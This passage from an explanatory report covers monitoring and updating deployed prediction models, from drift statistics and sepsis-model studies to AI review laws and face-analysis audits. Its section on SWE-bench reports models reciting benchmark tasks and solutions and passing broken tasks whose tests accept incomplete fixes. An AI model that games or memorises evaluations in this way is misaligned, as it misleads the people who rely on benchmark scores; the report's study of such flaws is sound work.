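PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the share of applicants in a given band when the developer built the model, and a is the share now. Suppose 86% of applicants used to have no missed payments, 10% had one and 4% had more, and the shares are now 76%, 17% and 7%. The index is 0.012 + 0.037 + 0.017, or about 0.07.

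A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable, so a lender following it would do nothing even though the share of applicants with a missed payment has risen from 14% to 24%. The rule also ignores sample size. With ten bands and only 100 applicants, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average. With three bands and 1,000 applicants, as here, it produces about 0.002, so this shift is certainly real. The cause might be a recession, or a data supplier's new file format that wrongly assigns more of other people's debts to applicants. Checking 50 of the records would probably show which.

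Measuring inputs can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the distribution of inputs stays the same. The lender needs outcomes to detect it, or an early substitute, such as the share of borrowers who are 30 days late three months after taking out a loan. It should compare loans of the same age. A lender that is growing fast has many young loans that haven't had time to default, so its overall default rate makes its loans look safer than they are.

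Complaints and overrides arrive sooner than defaults. Suppose the lender upholds 40 complaints a quarter on average. If complaints come independently, the count will typically vary by about √40, or 6, so 50 in one quarter is unremarkable but 60 is worth investigating. The lender should also divide the number of upheld complaints by the number of refusals, since both rise in a busy quarter.

A fall in complaints or overrides is harder to interpret. Complaints may drop because the lender fixed its name matching or because it hid the complaint form. If loan officers used to overrule 4% of the model's results and now overrule 1%, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. The lender can help distinguish between these last two explanations by planting files with known errors and seeing whether the officers catch them.

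### When a gap is more than chance

Suppose the formula predicted that 10% of the approved loans would default, and 13% did. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the lender divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation:

z = (D − Σ q) / √( Σ q(1 − q) )

Suppose each borrower's predicted probability of default is 10%. Among 1,000 loans, the lender expects 100 defaults and sees 130. The standard error is √90, or about 9.5 defaults, so the gap is 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 600 samples. Among 100 loans, the lender expects 10 defaults and sees 13. The standard error is 3 defaults, so the gap is 1.0 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three.

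The smaller sample doesn't show that the model is fine. If the true default rate is 13%, a test at the usual 5% level will detect the discrepancy in only about one in five samples of 100 loans. The lender needs about 840 loans for an 80% chance of detecting it. The calculation also assumes that borrowers default independently. If 30 of them work at a factory that closes, that assumption fails and the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated uncertainty.

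This tests calibration, and other measures could fail to reveal the problem. If every borrower's odds of repaying fall by the same proportion, the formula still ranks them in the right order, so AUROC, which measures only ranking, would hardly change. Accuracy would fall only from 90% to 87%, but the lender's losses from default would rise by almost a third. All of these figures cover approved loans only.

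An average can also hide where the errors are. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 borrowers are employees, of whom 92 default, and 200 are self-employed, of whom 38 default. The formula predicted a 10% default rate for both groups. The rate was 11.5% for employees, 1.4 standard errors above the prediction, and 19% for the self-employed, 4.2 standard errors above it. Tightening the rules for everyone would penalize employees for an error that mostly concerns the self-employed.

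### Monthly tests and false alarms

A lender that tests more often will notice problems sooner, but it will also get more false alarms. If the model is working perfectly and the lender runs twelve monthly tests at the 5% level, each on new loans, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If the lender tests five groups of borrowers separately every month, the chance of a false alarm during the year rises to 95%. Staff who investigate a false alarm every few months will soon stop taking alarms seriously. The lender could make each test stricter. With twelve tests a year, a significance level of 0.42% for each keeps the yearly risk at 5%, but a month's gap then has to reach about 2.9 standard errors to raise an alarm. Testing all loans since January together every month still raises a false alarm in about one year in five.

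Sequential monitoring allows the lender to check the default rate as often as it likes. The lender first chooses the smallest rise in the rate that matters, say from 10% to 13%, and starts with a total of 1. It multiplies the total by 0.13/0.10, or 1.3, each time a loan defaults, and by 0.87/0.90, or about 0.967, each time a borrower repays. If the true rate is still 10%, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the lender checks.

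After 100 loans with 13 defaults, the total is 1.6. After 1,000 loans with 130 defaults, it is about 100, well above the alarm threshold. If the true rate is 13%, the alarm comes after roughly 650 loans on average, sooner than the 840 that the single test requires. But the method is only good at detecting what the lender set it up to detect. At a true rate of 11%, the total usually shrinks, so the lender may never notice the change.

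A long good period delays the alarm. After 5,000 loans at 10%, the total is so close to zero that the lender would need about 5,000 more at 13% to trigger it. The usual remedy is to reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM that factories have used since the 1950s. False alarms then become certain in the long run, so the lender has to set the alarm level based on how many years it wants between them.

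This monitoring doesn't replace a scheduled review, because it only catches problems in the numbers someone chose to track. Statistics on loan defaults would not have revealed that the applicant's file contained a stranger's missed payment. This lender could sensibly check inputs weekly, update the sequential total as loans mature, and review everything else once a year, including a random sample of refusals and the accuracy of its letters. A new version, a new use or an economic shock should trigger an immediate full review.

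### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a deployed model failing an outside test is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

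This study is better evidence that hospitals had trusted a test done elsewhere than it is of drift, though people often cite it as a warning about drift. It didn't follow the model over time, so it can't show that the model had ever worked better at that hospital. Drift came later, when the arrival of Covid-19 patients set off spurious alerts. The same hospital switched the model off in April 2020, and a yearly review might have caught the problem months too late.

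Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside tests, so in at least one test it did worse than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other tools also performed less well, and much less consistently, in outside tests than in the company's own.

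Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same constants at every hospital, while the second is trained on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

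| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the threshold catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. For every 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 patients had sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of them flags 25 patients with sepsis and about 163 without it. The rarer a condition is, the more the false alerts outnumber the true ones, even when the model ranks patients well.

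The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the same model would have missed more of Michigan's sepsis patients. Measured performance also depends on the measure chosen. Michigan's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 when Wong and colleagues tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, rather than at any time in the visit.

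These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so some predictions may have been counted as correct because of the alert itself. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. They also excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, since the model can't score them reliably. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

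Hospitals benefit from a better version only if they install it. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version was released, Epic reported that 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used the first.

### How fast models decay

The Epic studies reveal little about how fast models decay, because each measured a single period. Vela and colleagues (2022) studied this directly in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*. They trained four types of model on 32 datasets from health care, finance, transport and weather, then tested them on later data without retraining. In 91% of cases the models got worse with age. Some declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

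The 91% is the share of model and dataset pairs that declined, even slightly, not the amount of accuracy lost. The researchers built these models for the experiment. A model in use may decay faster because people react to it, or more slowly because somebody maintains it.

Whether a model's performance appears to decline also depends on the measure. The lender's hypothetical problem, good ranking with bad probabilities, has happened in practice. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury in hospital patients and tested them over the following nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this.

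None of this supports a general rule, such as retraining every six months. A lender can estimate how long its own model will stay accurate by training on old loans and measuring how the errors grow in each later year, but this can't predict the next sudden shock.

### When the yardstick is wrong

A reassessment compares the model with a standard, and the standard may be wrong. If 30 of the lender's 130 recorded defaults were loans that borrowers had repaid, the true rate is 10% and the formula is fine. The formula would also wrongly appear to be failing if the lender started counting loans as defaulted after 60 days instead of 90. Payment holidays delay defaults, which can make a failing model appear accurate.

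SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented example from software engineering, is a set of 500 tasks based on real bug reports. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. Human engineers had already screened the set for faulty tasks, with three reviewing each task, and AI companies used it widely to compare their models. When progress slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

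OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions over details the task never mentioned, such as a function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

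OpenAI chose these tasks because models had trouble with them, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole set. But with about 82 flawed tasks out of 500, an honest solver might score no higher than around 84%, not far above the best scores at the time. Models could also score too high. Every leading model OpenAI tested could recite parts of some tasks or their official solutions, presumably from training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

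OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new set's tasks are broken too. An automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Models' scores on the set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 27% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. One reason models can pass broken tasks is that some tests accept incomplete fixes.

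OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use, but it published examples that other engineers can check. A lender can do an equivalent audit cheaply. Once a year, it can check the recorded outcomes for a sample of loans against the borrowers' payment records. The sample would include the loans where the model's prediction differed most from the recorded outcome.

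### What the law requires

| Rule | Who has to review | How often |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Developers of high-risk systems | Throughout the system's life, under a plan the developer writes |
| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | Deployers | At least once a year, and after a substantial modification |
| Colorado, 2026 act | No one | Never, though developers must report material updates |
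| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers, through an independent auditor | The bias audit must be less than a year old |
| US federal agencies, 2025 White House memo | Agencies that use high-impact AI | Continuing monitoring and periodic human review, with no fixed interval |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | On a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change |
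| US bank guidance, 2011 (replaced) | Banks | At least once a year |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No fixed interval |

Two American rules with a yearly minimum disappeared within a month of each other in 2026.

#### European Union

Under Article 72, developers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how a high-risk system performs, as the European Commission's *Article 72* page sets out. The data may come from deployers. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's amendments of July 2026 replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, but developers still have to write a plan. According to a summary of the proposal on the Austrian Parliament's website, the change was meant to allow more flexibility.

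The rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The rules that classify some systems built into products as high-risk don't apply until August 2028. It is therefore doubtful that the monitoring duty has been in force for those systems since August 2026, as the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists.

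The exemption for older systems may matter more than the dates. If a high-risk system is already in use before the rules apply, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The lender's formula could therefore escape the monitoring duty as long as the developer doesn't significantly change its design. It isn't clear whether refitting the constants each year would count as a significant change. The exemption could give developers a reason not to improve old models.

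#### Colorado and New York

Colorado dropped the annual impact assessments in its 2024 act, along with deployers' duty to check every year that their systems weren't discriminating. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that developers must still describe how to monitor a system and tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for three years. A lender in Colorado will therefore hear about a material update but has no duty under this act to test it.

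New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit comparing how often the tools select people from different groups, but few people enforce the requirement. The audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so if a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of the group it selects most often, the first group's impact ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees.

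*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. But in December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city agency had found one problem.

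#### Government agencies

The White House's April 2025 memo gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including systems that largely determine someone's access to benefits or credit. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Canada's federal departments must publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system, keep the assessment up to date, and monitor outcomes on a schedule. Neither government's rules apply to private lenders.

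#### Banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied to every bank the Fed supervised and called for a review of each model at least once a year. In April 2026 the Fed and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still describes testing before first use, monitoring, and comparing predictions with outcomes, and it extends this to models that banks buy from suppliers. But it leaves the timing to each bank and creates no enforceable standards, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

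The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI, so a bank that used a language model to assess loan files would have to rely on its general risk controls. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing the applicant costs a bank the roughly 300 euros it would have earned on her loan, and a loss that small is unlikely to make anyone reconsider a model.

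### Whether the law should fix a date

Lenders and applicants are harmed by different errors, which is a good reason to make reviews compulsory. A lender loses money on every default, so it will look for models that approve too many people. Refusing too many mostly harms applicants, who can't see the pattern. Voluntary testing also leaves gaps. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Fixing the review date in advance also makes it harder for managers to argue for a delay.

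Critics reply that model failures don't follow a fixed schedule. The 2026 bank guidance reflects this view by tying testing frequency to a model's purpose and how often the model changes. A yearly review is too infrequent during a pandemic and may be unnecessary for a stable model with little influence. New York's experience also suggests that companies can ignore a duty to publish an audit, or comply by publishing a number that leads to no decision.

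Small deployers have a statistical objection as well as a financial one. The law would make a lender with 100 loans a year pay for a test that would probably miss a rise in defaults from 10% to 13%. Article 72 partly addresses this by putting the duty on the developer, who can combine the results of ten such lenders and test 1,000 loans. But the same sepsis model had quite different results at the four health systems, and a combined figure would have hidden that. The small lender would still need to check its own records, complaints and refusals, which takes far fewer cases than a test of default rates.

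A workable law could set a maximum time between full reviews and require deployers to write down beforehand what they will measure and how bad a result must be before they act. Making these decisions in advance matters more than the exact interval, because a lender that sees a 13% result before choosing its tolerance can choose one that makes 13% acceptable.

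## Updating the model and showing that it improved

A review may find that 13% of a lender's borrowers defaulted when its formula predicted 10%. If the recorded defaults are real and the payment histories belong to the right people, the lender then has to decide how much of the formula to change. A small change needs little data but may leave part of the error in place. A larger change can remove more of the error, but it may also fit the formula to chance patterns in one year's loans.

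### From a new constant to withdrawal

| Action | What changes in the lender's formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the constant | 1.0 becomes 0.7 | The predictions are too high, or too low, for everyone |
| Recalibrate | The developer multiplies all three weights by the same number and resets the constant | The predictions are too extreme or too cautious |
| Refit | Each weight gets a new value | One feature has come to matter more or less than before |
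| Replace | The developer adds features or uses another type of model | The formula lacks relevant facts or has the wrong shape |
| Withdraw | The lender stops using the model | No available version is good enough, or a model shouldn't make this decision |

The predicted repayment rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the actual rate of 87% means odds of about 6.7 to 1. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the constant has to fall by

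ln(0.90 / 0.10) − ln(0.87 / 0.13) = 2.20 − 1.90 = 0.30

This approximation treats all approved applicants as having the same 90% chance of repaying. If half had an 85% chance and half 95%, the exact shift would be 0.31, so the error is small here. With the threshold still at 80%, the lender would now refuse all applicants whose estimated chance of repaying was between 80% and about 84% under the old formula.

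Recalibration estimates two numbers from the new outcomes, a and b:

new score = a + b × old score

If b is below 1, the old predictions were too extreme. With b = 0.8, the weights become 0.40 for income, 0.04 for debt payments and 0.64 for missed payments. A missed payment still counts against an applicant as much as having 1,600 euros less monthly income. As long as b is positive, neither a new constant nor recalibration changes how the formula ranks applicants, so AUROC stays the same. The factor that counted most against an applicant also stays the same, whereas refitting can change both that factor and AUROC.

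A lender that withdraws its model still has to decide on applications. If loan officers take over, the lender should check their decisions as carefully as it checked the model's. If it kept a copy of an earlier version, it can return to that instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Choosing an update

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for choosing among the first three actions. The developer refits the formula on the new data and tests whether the refitted version makes the recorded outcomes clearly more probable than each simpler version does. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

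1. Compare the refitted formula with the original. If it isn't clearly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has only a new constant. If it isn't clearly better, use the new constant.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the recalibrated version. If it isn't clearly better, use the recalibrated version. If it is, use the refitted one.

For a formula with three weights and a 5% significance level, the statistic has to exceed 9.5 in the first test, 7.8 in the second and 6.0 in the third. Running the tests in this order and stopping at the first failure keeps the overall risk of an unnecessary update close to 5%, although this risk rose to as much as 8% in simulations with little data.

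Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to do harm. The cancer was indolent in 20% of the hospital patients used to build the model, but in 49% of 278 men diagnosed through a screening programme. The refitted model beat the original by a wide margin, with a test statistic of 326, so a developer who ran only that test would have refitted. But its advantage over the version with a new constant was small, with a statistic of 7.3 when seven weights required 14.1. The procedure therefore chose the new constant. Refitting would have made predictions for new patients too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.86 where 1 is ideal. Refitting on only the first 100 patients would have given a slope of 0.76.

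The lender should compare this year's defaults with the predictions for the same borrowers, not with last year's default rate. A second example, a model of deaths after brain injury, shows why. Of the original patients, 24% had died, against 34% of the new ones, yet the old constant was almost exactly right because the new patients' recorded condition already accounted for their higher risk. The individual weights had changed, however, and with 822 patients the procedure selected a refit. This improved ranking only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.85 on a measure equivalent to AUROC.

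Sharon Davis and colleagues, who had found that the kidney injury models overstated risk, developed a similar test that also works for models without readable weights. When they tried it on hospital admissions, it sometimes recommended a simpler update with small samples than later results would have justified. They later combined the test with continuous monitoring of another kidney injury model. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, this led to one retraining and two recalibrations over six years. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk.

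#### Measured gains

Other medical studies also favour modest updates. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy it tested performed better than leaving the model unchanged, and that recalibrating did at least as well as refitting. The study's closed testing procedure, which could update the model once a quarter, kept the existing model in 12 of 24 quarters, changed only the constant in three, recalibrated in four and refitted in five.

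Updating a model can improve it a lot when conditions change quickly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted survival for hospital patients with Covid-19 and became less accurate as the pandemic went on. Updating reduced the average gap between predicted and observed survival by about 10 percentage points. All the updating methods did about equally well, and even changing only the constant was nearly as good as full recalibration. The ranking of patients was similar with every method.

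Updating a model that doesn't need it can make it slightly worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports a simulation in which the rate of events stayed constant and the updated models were less well calibrated than the one that wasn't updated. This is a good reason to measure a model's performance on new data before updating it, as instructed by the reporting guideline quoted in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

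The lender has 130 defaults and three weights, or about 43 defaults per weight. Vergouwe and colleagues simulated no more than 20 per weight, so the lender has enough data to consider refitting, at least for the kind of applicant it approves.

### Promises that an update breaks

Without the stranger's missed payment, the applicant had a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. After the constant falls by 0.30, her score drops to 1.2 and her probability to 0.77. The lender would refuse her again, although nothing about her has changed since the reviewer said she qualified.

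It is fairer to judge her complaint by the version of the formula that was in use when the lender refused her, because she is contesting a past decision. The lender could argue that the new formula better estimates her true probability, so the refusal was correct all along, but it isn't cancelling the loans it gave to similar applicants under the old formula.

It is harder to ensure that advice about the future still holds after an update. Suppose another applicant has the same figures and really did miss a payment. His letter said that the lender would approve him with an income of 4,373 euros. He finds a better job at 4,400 euros and applies again after the update. His score is now 0.7 + 2.2 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.1, which gives p = 0.75. The lender refuses him because he would now need an income of 4,973 euros.

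In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model and generated advice for the people it refused. They then trained a second model of the same kind on newer or corrected data and checked whether the second model would approve people who had followed the advice. Using data from credit scoring, education and criminal justice, they found that updating the model could invalidate advice from all the leading methods they tried.

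They also derived how often this happens when a linear model shifts without changing its weights, as the lender's does when only the constant falls:

share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here δ is the size of the shift and 1/ρ is the average margin by which the advice clears the old threshold. The formula assumes that the margins follow an exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are large. If the margin averages 0.30 points, a shift of 0.30 invalidates 63% of the advice. If it averages 1 point, the same shift invalidates 26%. Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest sufficient change, which leaves hardly any margin. Rawal and colleagues prove that advice that requires less effort is, on average, more likely to fail.

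In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Upadhyay and colleagues propose building the margin in. Their method, ROAR, looks for altered data x′ that minimise

max over δ in Δ of [ loss(f_δ(x′), approval) ] + λ × d(x, x′)

Here f_δ is the model after a change δ, and Δ is the set of changes under which the developer wants the advice to remain valid. For each candidate x′, the program finds the worst change in Δ, and it favors candidates that the changed model would still approve. If Δ includes a fall of 0.30 in the constant, the man's letter would give 4,973 euros as the target from the start. The advice would remain valid after the update, but if the lender never changed the formula, the man would have needed 600 euros a month less.

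Later research has described the trade-off more precisely but has not removed it. Hamman and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, give a way to estimate how likely a counterfactual is to remain valid after ordinary retraining, which may change a neural network's parameters a lot but its predictions only a little. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, found that deleting as few as two people's records from the training data could invalidate up to 95% of the advice. That was the worst case, but lenders do have to delete and correct records.

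The lender could also bear the risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes. If it earns 300 euros on a repaid loan and loses 1,200 on a default, as in the earlier example, a borrower with a 0.77 probability of repaying costs it about 47 euros on average. This cost is small, but it rises with the size of the loan and the size of the shift. At the least, a letter should give the model version and the date its figures expire. After a refit, the developer should also rerun the fidelity tests on new letters, because the main reasons may have changed.

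### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the developer refits the formula and tests both versions on the same 1,000 cases, for which the right decision is known.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. To see whether chance could explain the rise, the developer can use McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 900 cases on which the versions were both right or both wrong, and compares the other two numbers:

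(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

If neither version were really better, a value of at least 4.0 would occur about 4.6% of the time. The result is therefore just significant at the usual 5% level, but a common correction for small samples lowers the statistic to 3.6, which is just short of significance. If the new version had corrected 20 cases and spoiled none, accuracy would also have risen to 92%, but the statistic would have been 20.

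The overall accuracy figure doesn't show the 40 newly wrong cases, which are 4% of the total, or whom they harm. If the new version is stricter, the 60 corrections may be defaulters the lender would now refuse, and the 40 new errors people who would have repaid. The lender then saves 72,000 euros and gives up 12,000, while 40 good borrowers lose their loans. If the new version is more lenient, the 60 may be good borrowers it now approves, and the 40 defaulters. The lender then earns 18,000 euros and loses 48,000. The same rise in accuracy could therefore mean a gain of 60,000 euros or a loss of 30,000. To count newly approved borrowers correctly, the lender needs outcomes for people the old version refused, for example from random approvals.

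New errors can also cluster in one group. If 30 of the 40 concern the 200 self-employed people in the test, the update has made the decision worse for 15% of them. Somebody should read all 40 files before the release. Reading them takes perhaps a day or two.

#### When staff know the old version's habits

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate model can make the people who work with it less accurate. Users learn from experience when to trust a model and when to overrule it. If an update introduces errors in cases where the old version was reliable, users keep trusting the model in those cases. A loan officer who has learned to check the model's output only for self-employed applicants won't notice that the new version makes mistakes on applicants who work for an employer.

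Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here that is 860 out of 900, or 95.6%. They also add a penalty to training for errors that the old version didn't make. This preserves more of what users have learned but sometimes reduces accuracy.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan and colleagues (2021) call new errors of this kind in image recognition "negative flips". Their method trains the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one classified correctly. A developer shouldn't push such methods too far, because an old model may have been right for a bad reason. If the old formula refused some risky applicants only because they had a stranger's missed payment on file, the corrected version will get those cases wrong, and the lender should accept these new errors.

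### Why a test set wears out

Developers usually try many new versions of a model, keep the best and test again, often on the same cases. On 1,000 cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is really 90% accurate typically varies by about 0.95 percentage points. If a developer tries 20 versions that are all 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 91.8% on average. This 1.8-point gain is due to chance, yet it is almost as large as the improvement in the example. Versions of one formula tend to make the same errors, which reduces the effect, but it can grow again if the developer keeps adjusting the best version.

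In *The reusable holdout*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) showed the danger of reusing a test set. They generated data with random labels, so no model could truly be right more than half the time. An analyst who repeatedly used the same test set to choose features still appeared to find a model that did much better. They propose putting a program between the analyst and the test set. For each question, the program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the test data. It reports the training answer if the two are close, and otherwise the test answer with some random noise added. The analyst then learns much less about the particular test cases, and can ask many more questions before the results become unreliable.

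Reuse doesn't always do this much damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used for years. Scores fell on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on the larger collection, but the models that led on the old test mostly still led on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that the models hadn't adapted to the old test set.

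Loans mature every month and give a lender new test data, so it can develop versions of its model on older loans and test only the final candidate on the latest ones. The developer should report how many versions it tried along with the test result. This would also help an outside reviewer, because a two-point gain is stronger evidence of improvement if it came from a single attempt than if it was the best of 20.

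### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a procedure for models that need repeated updates. A developer may have to apply again before making a significant change to an authorised device. That would discourage improvements to AI software, so the developer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things in it:

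- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods by which the developer will develop, validate and implement them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to accept such plans. According to National Law Review, the FDA issued its guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025. The guidance covers all three main routes to market, including the one for the riskiest devices.

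In February 2020, before the guidance existed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future modifications. Such an authorisation shows that the FDA found the plan acceptable, but not that the later versions were better, since the agency reviews the plan before any updates exist. How much protection the procedure gives depends on whether the developer follows its own tests and whether those tests are strict enough to stop a bad version.

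The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes to it do not count as a substantial modification if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment.

No regulator requires the lender to have such a plan, but one would be useful. It might allow the developer to lower or raise the constant by up to 0.5 after at least 100 new defaults, if the gap were larger than chance would explain. The developer would compare both versions on the latest loans, and stop if decisions got worse for more than 5% of any group. The plan would also say who approves the release, how long the lender honours old letters and how to restore the previous version. The plan could not have covered the name-matching fault in advance, so anything outside its limits would need a fresh decision.

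### Outside tests of face analysis software

The examples so far assume that a company wants to find its errors. The best evidence that outside tests can change a product comes from software that classifies faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on photographs of parliamentarians from African and European countries. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

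Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not covered.

| Company | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
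| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. IBM had a new version ready after 66 days, and the other two after about 190. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, for whom the audit had found the worst results. The auditors had not given the test photographs to any company, so the companies could not have trained their products on them.

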